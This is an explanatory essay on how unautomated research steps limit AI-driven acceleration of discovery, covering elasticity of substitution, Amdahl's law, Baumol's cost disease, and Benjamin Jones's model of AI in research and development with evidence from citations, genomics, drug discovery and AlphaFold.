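# Unautomated steps in research and their effect on AI-driven growth

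## Research as a chain of steps that need one another

A research project involves posing a question, choosing a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, trying the result in the real world and checking that it holds. Economists who model innovation call each of these activities a research task, and they call a task a bottleneck when its slow improvement limits the output of the whole project. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does a good deal of the reading, calculating and coding in research quickly, but it does much less of the work that requires a laboratory, patients or months of waiting. How much discovery speeds up depends on whether plentiful thinking can make up for scarce experiments, and so do some forecasts of very rapid economic growth.

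### A cancer drug from question to result

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones lists the steps that can go into developing a cancer drug. Researchers identify an oncogenic mutation, a change in a gene that drives cells towards cancer. They work out the structure of the protein involved and what it does in the cell. The protein's folded shape only partly explains its function, because cells attach phosphate groups to proteins after making them, and these groups change how the proteins behave. To study the proteins, researchers need instruments such as cryo-electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. They then search for a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway strongly enough and with few side effects, and test candidates in cells, animals and people.

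Part of this list is cognitive labour, meaning research work that consists of thinking, reading, writing and coding, whether people or AI do it. AI has greatly reduced the work needed for one item on the list, predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold, the system that does this, brought its makers a Nobel Prize. But Jones judges that a radical gain at so narrow a set of tasks does not by itself speed up drug design very much. A team with a perfect protein structure still has to find a compound and then observe its effects on a living body. Some of that observation is a serial step, meaning that it must wait for an earlier step to finish and that extra workers or machines do not shorten it.

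The steps differ by field. An economist who wants to use confidential US Census data needs a question and a statistical strategy, then the Census Bureau's approval, then access to a secure data centre. The economist then writes the code, runs robustness checks and goes through a disclosure process. AI can shorten the coding, but the Bureau still has to give its approval.

The length of the list also depends on how finely the research is divided. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers, divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. A claim that AI does half of the tasks in a field therefore means little unless the field's tasks are listed.

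### The idea production function

Growth economists fold such lists into an idea production function, a formula that maps research inputs, and the stock of existing ideas, to the rate of new ideas. In its simple form it is a product:

new ideas per year = ζ × R × Z^φ

R is research effort. Z is the stock of ideas, which in practice means the level of whatever researchers want to improve, such as an economy's productivity or the survival of heart patients. ζ is a fixed number that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the stock of ideas affects how easily researchers find new ones. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is above zero, as a better microscope does, and harder if it is below zero, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

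If φ is below 1, constant research effort yields falling growth. Dividing both sides by Z gives the growth rate, ζ × R × Z^(φ−1), and the last factor shrinks as Z rises. With φ = 0.5, for example, a research workforce that adds 2 units a year to a stock of 100 produces growth of 2%. When the stock reaches 200, the same workforce adds about 2.8 units a year, but growth falls to 1.4%. To keep growth at 2%, the workforce would have to grow by 1% a year.

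In his 2022 review *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the general rule that the long-run growth rate equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. In the simple formula above, the degree of increasing returns is 1/(1 − φ). He says US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising intensity of research. Benjamin Jones points to evidence that φ is below 1 both for economy-wide productivity and for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If so, a sudden jump in research effort would raise growth more at first than later.

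AI enters the formula through R. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but if machines could supply research effort, R could grow as fast as the machines multiplied and improved, and the ideas they found could improve the machines further. Whether this loop works depends on what R consists of.

### How tasks combine

The usual way to build research effort out of tasks is a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For two equally important tasks, which a laboratory does in amounts a and b, it reads:

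R = [½ a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily one task replaces the other. Its exact meaning comes from prices. If one task becomes 1% dearer relative to the other, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will do about σ% less of it, relative to the other. With σ below 1 the laboratory cuts back by less than the price has risen, so the dearer task takes up a growing share of the budget. (Benjamin Jones writes the same property as θ = (σ − 1)/σ, so that his θ = −1 is σ = 1/2.)

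Let a be thinking and b be experiments. Both start at 1, so R also starts at 1. The table shows R after AI multiplies thinking while experiments stay at 1, and R when there are no experiments.

| How the tasks combine | σ | Thinking × 100 | Thinking × 1,000,000 | Thinking × 100, no experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes: R is the average | infinite | 50.5 | 500,000.5 | 50 |
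| Product: R is the square root of a × b | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1/2 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 0 |
| Strict complements: R is the smaller of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If thinking and experiments are perfect substitutes, the laboratory could stop running experiments and lose little research. If research is the product of the two, the laboratory needs some experiments, but enough thinking can still produce any amount of research, though each further gain takes more thinking than the last. If they are strict complements, extra thinking adds nothing until someone runs another experiment. Much of the argument about AI and research concerns values of σ between 0 and 1, where extra thinking increases research only up to a ceiling set by the experiments. At σ = 1/2, that ceiling is twice the original amount of research.

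Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), call tasks with σ below 1 weak links. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still be finite and would be determined by the remaining task. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea to entire economies, where a problem at one point in a production chain can cut output substantially if the inputs are complements.

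These models include a second kind of substitution, within a single task, where people and machines are perfect substitutes. Either a technician or a program can read a given scan, for example, and the laboratory uses whichever is cheaper. Automating a task moves it from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly, so the task is no longer a weak link. Improving machines at tasks they already do cannot have this effect. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past productivity growth to this switch, repeated over more and more tasks.

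### Amdahl's law

The same arithmetic appears in computing, where it concerns time. Suppose a project takes ten months, four of thinking and then six of experiment. If AI doubles the speed of the thinking, the project takes eight months and runs 1.25 times as fast. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time, the six months of experiment remain, so faster thinking alone can make the project at most 10/6, or 1.67, times as fast. Shortening the experiment to three months would then double that speed.

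If the part of a task that takes a share P of the original time becomes N times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − P) + P/N). As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 − P), the limit given in teaching notes such as UMSL's *Moore's Law*. Benjamin Jones observes that this formula, known as Amdahl's law, combines the speeds of the parts as a weighted harmonic mean, so it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/2.

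The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He was arguing against the fashion for building computers with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production runs at the time were housekeeping (moving and managing data), which seemed to have to be done in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve this work but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the computer to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

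Amdahl's limit assumes a problem of fixed size. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that with larger problems the sequential part shrinks to a negligible share, and large arrays of processors become very efficient. Research may allow something similar. A team whose thinking costs almost nothing could plan each experiment far more carefully, or choose projects that need fewer experiments. The six months are also easier to shorten in some laboratories than in others. Money saved on thinking can pay for more technicians if a shortage of them is slowing the experiment, but it can't help if the experiment is slow because cells take weeks to grow. Amdahl himself granted that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another, but he argued that the remaining ones had been left because they were not easy to clear.

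### Slow sectors, O-rings and too many ideas

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) makes a related argument about whole economies. Output per hour rises steadily in some activities, such as manufacturing, but can hardly rise in others, such as live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' labour, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that. Wages in both sectors rise together, so the cost of a concert climbs without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner. If people keep buying the same mix of concerts and air conditioners, workers gradually move into the slow sector and growth slows toward zero.

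Baumol's formula for the growth rate of total output is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time, and K is the starting ratio of workers in the slow sector to workers in the fast one. If the two sectors start with equal numbers of workers and r is 2%, the economy begins by growing 1% a year. A century later it grows by 0.24% a year, and 88% of its workers are in the slow sector.

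Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the idea against US industry data for 1948 to 2001. Stagnant sectors showed rising relative prices and falling relative output, and their growing share tended to lower overall productivity growth. But Baumol thought the division between stagnant sectors and others was a matter of degree. Jet aircraft had raised the hourly output of a professor who flew to California to lecture, and the mass media had supplied close substitutes for live performance. Any list of unautomated research steps therefore has to allow for the possibility that someone will invent a replacement for a slow step.

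Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, looked at mistakes instead of costs. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's production function, each task preserves some percentage of the product's value, and the percentages multiply, so ten tasks at 95% leave 60% of the value and a hundred at 99% leave 37%.

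This is the product case, σ = 1, except that quality at a task cannot exceed 100%, so perfecting one of those ten tasks raises the result only from 60% to 63%. Quantity also cannot replace quality, since two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. Kremer also considered production in sequence, where a mistake at a late stage destroys all the earlier work, as when a drug fails in its last trial. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands.

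Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) deals more directly with research. It treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and concludes that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing them into usable form. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the model, gives an example that starts with a hundred ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these are good, the next round starts with 149 ideas and the one after with 210. By the sixth period there are 153 million new pairs to try. If each trial costs a million dollars, as the essay assumes, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million of them. From then on, the pace of progress depends on the resources available for testing ideas rather than on the supply of ideas.

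How much AI can help with this depends on which resource is scarce. In Weitzman's model, the scarce resource is the economic resources that research uses up, and thinking accounts for only some of them. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, which the same essay describes, it is the mental capacity to sort through combinations, which AI supplies directly. They still expected the relief to be temporary, because there are eventually too many combinations for any searcher. Just 266 ideas can combine in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. But mathematicians and inventors discard most combinations without considering them, and an AI with good enough judgement might do the same.

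Task models of AI draw on all this work. Joseph Zeira started this approach in 1998 with a model in which machines take over production one task at a time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it in 2019 to study AI, including the automation of research.

### Growth explosions

A growth explosion is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into a year. This is the strictest sense of the term, the one Jones and Tonetti use when they speak of incomes becoming infinite in finite time. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped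 it.

In the idea production function, a fixed research effort leads to an explosion only if φ exceeds 1, and the evidence is against that. If machines do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to Z, then R is also proportional to Z. The exponent on Z becomes φ + 1, and an explosion follows for any φ above zero. But if one task is left to a fixed number of people and σ is below 1, that task puts an upper limit on R, however many machines there are. The exponent then falls back towards φ, and the growth rate eventually declines.

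Economists disagree about how long such a ceiling would last. If some research tasks are never automated, the ceiling is permanent, and AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Benjamin Jones leans towards strong limits, expecting that even extremely capable AI won't transform growth unless it can do most research tasks. In simulations by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the remaining tasks act more like a delay. Automation produces ideas that speed up further automation, but growth accelerates slowly and explodes only once the last tasks are automated.

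Others doubt that the remaining tasks must delay progress for long, especially in AI research, where much of the work is software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though it calls the evidence on computing power mixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled AI that improves AI with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human workforce. For progress to keep accelerating in this model, AI must both take over new tasks fast enough and get more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. Neither can substitute for the other. When both rates were calibrated to recent AI progress, the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations.

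## How much faster research gets when only some steps are automated

Benjamin Jones's 2025 model calculates how much more progress a laboratory, company or public institute can make on a fixed research budget when AI improves at some research tasks or takes over new ones. It leaves out the feedback loop in which new ideas improve the machines that find them. The result depends on the automation share (the fraction of research tasks that machines do), how productive the machines are at those tasks, and σ. In most of his calculations, Jones sets σ to 1/2, which is about what he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated for the median research field.

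### A laboratory with a fixed budget

Machines in this model include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. People can do every task, but machines can do only some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would. The laboratory takes wages and machine prices as given and divides its budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

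Suppose machines do half of the tasks, and that a unit of machine work costs $1 and a unit of human work $4. With σ = 1/2, the cheapest way to produce a unit of research then costs

(½ × √1 + ½ × √4)² = $2.25

For other values of σ below 1, the exponent 1 − σ replaces the square root and 1/(1 − σ) replaces the square. A laboratory with $900,000 a year gets 400,000 units of research, and spends $300,000 on machines and $600,000 on people. Machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, so the machine cost share, s, is one third. This share can never exceed the automation share, because the laboratory uses machines only where they cost no more than people and, with σ below 1, does not buy enough extra machine work to make up for the lower price.

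Machines are better at some tasks than at others, and when σ is low, the weaker tasks also hold down their overall productivity. If AI becomes a hundred times as productive at half of the machine tasks and no better at the other half, the ordinary average of the two is about fifty. In the model, with σ = 1/2 and equal productivity at the start, the machines as a whole become only 3.3 times as productive. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) compared taking a test, where 98% is an excellent result, with building a rocket, which does not fly if 2% of the system fails. Most AI benchmarks report the ordinary average, so an AI can score high and still improve research only slightly.

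### Better machines at the same tasks

If machines become 1% more productive, the rate of progress rises by s%, or a third of 1% in the example. The same machine work then costs 1% less, which frees $3,000, or a third of 1% of the $900,000 budget, for the laboratory to spend on more research. Jones takes s = 1/3 because labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending according to US and OECD sources, though he notes that much of the rest pays for buildings and materials.

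The rule only works for small gains, because s shrinks as machines improve. After a tenfold gain in productivity, machines would take 14% of the example laboratory's budget, and after a hundredfold gain about 5%, so each further improvement matters less. If machine productivity rises by a factor of g, progress rises by a factor of

[(1 − s) + s × g^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 1/2, a tenfold gain in productivity yields about 1.7 times the progress, and a hundredfold gain yields 2.04 times. As g grows without limit, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the multiple approaches a ceiling of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) = 2.25. At that limit in the example, machine work is free, a unit of research costs (½ × √4)² = $1, and the laboratory gets 900,000 units instead of 400,000.

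Even this figure overstates AI's effect, because it assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including centrifuges and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and is initially as productive on average as the other machines, it starts with a sixth of the budget. Infinitely productive AI then raises progress by a factor of (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

Each of these ceilings equals q^(−1/(1−σ)), where q is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI does not improve. At σ = 1/2 this is 1/q², so the ceiling is 2.25 if those tasks took two thirds of the budget and 1.44 if they took five sixths.

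A factor of 1.44 would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and 1.44 times that is 2.6%. Jones points out that 150 years at 2.6% would make people about 50 times as rich as they are today.

### Taking over more tasks

AI can also take over work that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of their current tasks that people keep, and γ (gamma) the automation share at the start. Progress then rises by a factor of

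[ρ(1 − s) + s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ × g^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

The first term stands for the tasks people still do, and the second stands for the machine tasks. There are now more machine tasks, but they are cheaper if g is above 1. The table applies the formula to the example laboratory, with s = 1/3, σ = 1/2 and γ = 1/2.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
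| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, and the tasks people keep took half of the budget before automation, research can become at most 4 times faster. If AI takes over 90%, the remaining tasks took one fifteenth of the budget, and the limit is 225 times. The actual speedup would stay well below that limit for a long time, since a hundredfold improvement in the machines makes research only 59 times faster. The last row has no limit because people do none of the tasks and every machine has improved.

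The "machines no better" column is based on the assumption that AI has the same cost advantage on its new tasks as machines already have on their old ones. Full automation then brings the price of all work down to $1 and multiplies progress by 2.25. If machine work cost as much as human work, automating every task would add nothing. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result for automation in the past. Firms switch a task to machines when the two costs are equal, so the switch adds no growth, and the gain comes later as the machines improve.

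In the table, the laboratory's other equipment also improves along with AI. Suppose instead that half of the machine budget pays for things like microscopes and buildings, which AI does not improve. With 90% of human tasks automated, the untouched tasks then account for 23% of the original budget instead of 7%, and the ceiling falls from 225 to about 18. So once AI does most of the human work, most of the remaining bottleneck is equipment.

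### The threshold for a tenfold acceleration

Some writers use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That revolution made economic growth about 10 to 20 times as fast as before 1700, so Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress at least ten times as fast.

In the example laboratory, AI that takes over half of the human tasks can speed up progress by at most a factor of nine, however good it is. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over more than about 53% of the tasks, since at that share it would have to be infinitely productive. For the same speedup, machines must become roughly 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, roughly ten times if it takes over 80%, and 4.4 times if it takes over all of them.

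Jones applies this to a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a very capable AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. With σ = 1/2, these AIs would not speed up progress tenfold in a field where more than half of the human tasks cannot be done on a computer. Jones thinks that pure mathematics and software design could pass the threshold, because the work is nearly all thinking, but that drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly.

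The threshold depends on σ, though, so it is not always about half. With s still at 1/3, the same formula gives a threshold of about 30% of human tasks if σ is 2/3, and about 70% if σ is 0.3. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, the threshold at σ = 1/2 rises from 53% to about 78%.

### Where the freed money and people go

The ceiling of 2.25 is the product of two gains. If machine work becomes free and people do as much work as before, research output rises to 1.5 times its original level, because machine tasks no longer limit it. The laboratory can also spend the $300,000 it no longer needs for machines on hiring more people, which raises total human work to 1.5 times its original level. Together, they multiply research output by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

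The second gain requires the laboratory to be able to use equipment money to hire useful people. That may be impossible, because a grant may cover only equipment or the right specialists may not exist. If neither money nor people can move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling becomes (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) instead of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti derive this version for whole economies, "assuming no other changes". In their example, AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and that work accounts for a third of GDP. Output then rises by half if σ = 1/2.

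The two versions differ at every σ. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, the ceiling is 1.8 if money can move between tasks and 1.2 if it can't. At σ = 3/4, the figures are 5.1 and 3.4. Even if tasks are strict complements (σ = 0), infinitely productive machines multiply progress by 1.5 when money can move, purely because the laboratory can move the money it saves on automated tasks to the others.

When AI also takes over human tasks, the ceiling depends on whether people, as well as money, can move between tasks. The next table gives the ceilings for infinitely productive machines at σ = 1/2 and s = 1/3. In the middle column, the number of researchers is fixed, but all those whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks.

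| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Nothing moves | People move | People and money move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 150 | 225 |

In this example, once AI takes over more than a third of human tasks, being able to reallocate people matters more than being able to reallocate money. For research to become ten times faster, AI must take over 53% of human tasks if both people and money can be reallocated, about 61% if only people can, and 85% if neither can.

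There is some reason to expect people to move to the remaining tasks, at least within a job. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the unautomated tasks. In the model, automating one task lets the worker spend more time on each of the others and do them better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by a co-author of that paper, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on integrative diagnosis.

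Moving people to the remaining tasks is less plausible on the scale that the 90% row requires, where each task gets ten times as many people as before and all of them have to be useful. Programmers whose work AI has taken over cannot simply start running animal experiments, and an experiment that already has enough staff gains little from more. Money may be equally hard to move. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the stocks of human researchers and chips are both fixed, so a laboratory cannot trade one for the other. For a field that has to work with the specialists it already has, the true figure probably lies between the first two columns.

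If no resources move between steps and the elasticity of substitution σ is 1/2, making machines g times as productive multiplies the rate of progress by 1/((1 − s) + s/g), where s is the machines' share of the budget. This is Amdahl's law, with a share of the budget in place of a share of the time. When s = 1/3, a tenfold improvement in the machines gives 1.43 times the progress, and a hundredfold improvement gives 1.49 times.

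*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to work that people do with AI agents. The novel part of a job limits how much agents can speed it up, because one person has to think that part through. More agents can still get through more routine problems in the same time.

The right version depends on what is scarce. Jones's higher ceilings fit better when a laboratory can move money from computing to technicians, and the lower ceilings fit better when a step consists of waiting.

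### What the model holds fixed

These multiples apply just after AI improves, before the stock of ideas has changed. If φ is below 1, the growth rate then starts to fall. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year and AI raises this 2.25 times, to 4.5%. With no further change in research effort, growth returns to 2% after about 56 years if φ is 0.5, or about nine years if φ is −2, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their simulations. Research remains permanently 2.25 times as fast at each level of knowledge, however, so a result that was ten years away arrives in under four and a half.

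Fixed prices are a reasonable assumption for a single laboratory, which can hire a few more technicians without affecting their wages. Jones extends the assumption to all research because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if AI frees money in every laboratory of a field at once, they will all try to hire the same people. In the extreme case where the number of suitable people cannot grow, higher wages absorb all the freed money and the 2.25 drops back to 1.5. Jones says that fixed prices fit best while bottlenecks are strong, and that wider effects matter once AI overcomes them. That makes the figure of 225 the least reliable of his results, since an acceleration of that size would change wages and prices everywhere.

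The budget could also grow, since progress in the model is proportional to spending and a funder whose dollar buys 2.25 times as much progress has good reason to spend more. But some of the extra research may be wasted, because teams working in parallel duplicate one another's results. Tadepalli allows for this with a parameter that makes a doubling of research less than double the rate of progress. For example, if progress rose with the three-quarters power of research, an arbitrary choice, 225 would become 58.

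Another assumption is that the list of tasks stays the same. Jones cites a discussion of his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the important ones. One reason is that new tools can create new human tasks. AI could do this by making mistakes that somebody has to catch, and Jones expects laboratories to add checking tasks where errors have serious consequences. If AI has automated 90% of human tasks with infinite productivity, adding human checking tasks as large as those that once took 5% of the budget lowers the ceiling from 225 to about 73.

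Invention can also reduce the number of slow steps. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed but allow new ways of doing each one. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. A laboratory that found a quick substitute for a slow experiment would gain in the same way, and in Jones's terms this counts as automating one more task.

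Jones also assumes that people are equally productive at all tasks, so 90% of human tasks account for 90% of the spending on people. Jones and Tonetti drop this assumption. They argue that machines tend to take over the tasks at which human labour is expensive, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If the last 10% of human tasks took only 5% of the spending on people, the ceiling would be 900 instead of 225. In research, AI might instead take over the cheap desk work first and leave expensive hospital and laboratory work to people. If the last 10% took 20% of the spending on people, the ceiling would be 56. The number of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up unless their share of spending is also known.

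Finally, the model assumes that a laboratory can automate any one task without affecting how well people do the others. *Workflows and Automation* considers workers who learn from one task how to do another. An economist who stops cleaning her own data, for instance, may get worse at noticing when a result is wrong. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked in this way adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines cannot do. Automating the rest of the group adds more.

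The order of the steps may also matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several adjacent ones as a chain, without a person in between. They find that people use AI less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered among manual ones. Two laboratories where AI could do the same share of tasks may therefore gain quite different amounts, depending on how often the work has to go back to a person.

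## Evidence on how strongly one slow step holds back the rest

Jones takes σ = 1/2 from a study of teams of people and applies it to machines. Other evidence comes from the history of fields in which one step became thousands or millions of times cheaper. Both kinds of evidence suggest that σ is below 1 in most research, but they are too imprecise to show whether very good AI would double the pace of a field or multiply it by ten.

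### The citation records of teams

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They followed people from one team to another to give each person an index of how well cited their work tends to be. They then looked for the kind of average of the members' indices that best predicts the number of citations a team's work receives.

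Suppose one member of a two-person team has an index of 9 and the other an index of 1. If their joint papers do as well as those of two people who each have an index of 5 (the arithmetic mean), the strong member fully makes up for the weak one. Matching a pair who each have an index of 3 (the geometric mean) would correspond to σ = 1, and matching a pair who each have 1.8 (the harmonic mean) to σ = 1/2. If the papers do no better than those of two people who each have an index of 1, the members are strict complements.

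Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones's summary, σ appears to be below 1 in every field and is about 1/2 in the median field. In a typical field, the weaker member therefore matters more. Raising the stronger member's index in the example from 9 to 90 would increase the harmonic mean only from 1.8 to 1.98, while raising the weaker member's index from 1 to 2 would increase it to 3.3.

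However, Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people tend to choose co-authors with records similar to their own, so unequal teams are unusual. A famous scientist who publishes with a little-known one may be supervising a student's side project for an hour a week. If the paper attracts few citations because the famous scientist hardly worked on it, the data will look as though a weak colleague held the famous scientist back, and the estimate of σ will be too low.

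### From people to machines

Jones acknowledges that the study varies people, not machines, but argues that the same analytic principles apply. The method does apply to machines, since one can vary any research input and observe the effect on output. It is much less certain that the study's estimate for people also holds for machines.

One problem is that team members don't correspond to separate tasks. Two co-authors may both choose the question, write the code and argue about the result, so their σ describes how well one person's ability makes up for another's. A laboratory that adopts AI needs to know instead how well extra thinking makes up for missing experiments. The few estimates that do concern machines measure σ between computing power and researchers in AI companies, and they differ on whether it is above or below 1.

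The data also cover too narrow a range. Citation records can show what happens when one member is ten times as well cited as another, but a machine can become a million times cheaper. The table shows how much research output rises when one of two equally important tasks improves and the other does not.

| σ | One task × 10 | One task × 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 14 |
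| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |

It would be hard to tell 2.7 from 3.2 in noisy citation data, but the same two values of σ give 14 and 1,000 for a millionfold improvement. The table also assumes that σ stays the same however far apart the two tasks get, and no study of people can check that.

Jones offers two rougher tests that do not depend on people. The first is whether failure at a single critical step ruins the whole project. If it does, σ is at most 1, which rules out perfect substitutes but not the product case. The second is whether progress explodes when an important step improves enormously. It should if σ = 1 and the step makes up a fair share of the work, whereas if σ is below 1, progress levels off.

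### Fields where one step became far cheaper

Computing has improved more than any other research tool. In his 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones estimated that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. He attributed the gap to the slow sectors Baumol described, such as restaurants.

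Jones takes his research example from his own field, economics. He estimates that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. If a lifetime means 40 years of full-time work, the computer is nearly five million times as fast. If hand calculation had once made up a third of economics and σ were equal to 1, the field would now advance about 170 times as fast as it did before computers. In the talk, Jones granted that it is hard to say how to measure progress in economics, but he saw no sign of even a tenfold acceleration. Faster regressions do not give economists the convincing models and research designs they still lack for many of their questions.

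The calculation is too favorable to σ = 1, though, because before computers, economists used small datasets or did without, rather than spending a third of their time inverting huge matrices. The gain of five million applies to a task nobody used to attempt, so it overstates how much time the computer saved.

The change from manual to automated work is clearer in particle physics. In the 1960s, people examined photographs of particle tracks one by one. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and automatic systems discard all but about a thousand of those crossings before any physicist sees the data. The field has used machine learning for around four decades, according to AI4HEP, a British pilot project on AI in particle physics. Yet people still do much of the important work, a point Jones takes from Bronwyn Hall's *Comment on "Artificial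 Intelligence in Research and Development"* (2025). Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not find it until 2012, largely because they first needed a collider powerful enough to produce it. They also needed computers, because no number of people examining photographs could have kept up with that collider. Computing must therefore once have been a bottleneck too.

According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 200,000, while no measure of medical progress has risen by anything close to that.

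Drug discovery is the most discouraging case. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The laboratory steps had improved greatly over the same decades. By their account, new methods of synthesis let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds against a protein, had cut the cost of such tests about tenfold since the mid-1990s.

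Low σ can explain why these gains helped so little, but not an 80-fold decline, since a better tool should never make research slower. Scannell and colleagues gave other reasons for the decline. A new drug has to beat all the good older drugs, which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious, companies spent freely when money was plentiful, and the industry may have put too much faith in brute-force screening.

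That last point matters for σ because a step can become cheaper and worse at the same time. A robot can test a million compounds against an isolated protein, but a compound that sticks to the protein may do nothing for a patient. Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug discovery as a search that relies on imperfect tests. In their model, a fall of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and the effect in patients can cancel a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in the number of compounds tested. Screening is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a step improves, and better evidence that a laboratory can automate the wrong version of a step.

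### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a cleaner test in one respect, because its predictions are often accurate enough to use in place of a measured structure. Biologists had determined around 200,000 protein structures by experiment over half a century. In 2022 AlphaFold's makers released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

Jones thinks AlphaFold alone does little to speed up drug design because other steps remain, but he does not base this view on a measurement of AlphaFold's effects. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reported that structural biologists who used AlphaFold deposited more new experimental structures than comparable colleagues, and that clinical papers and patents were more likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold.

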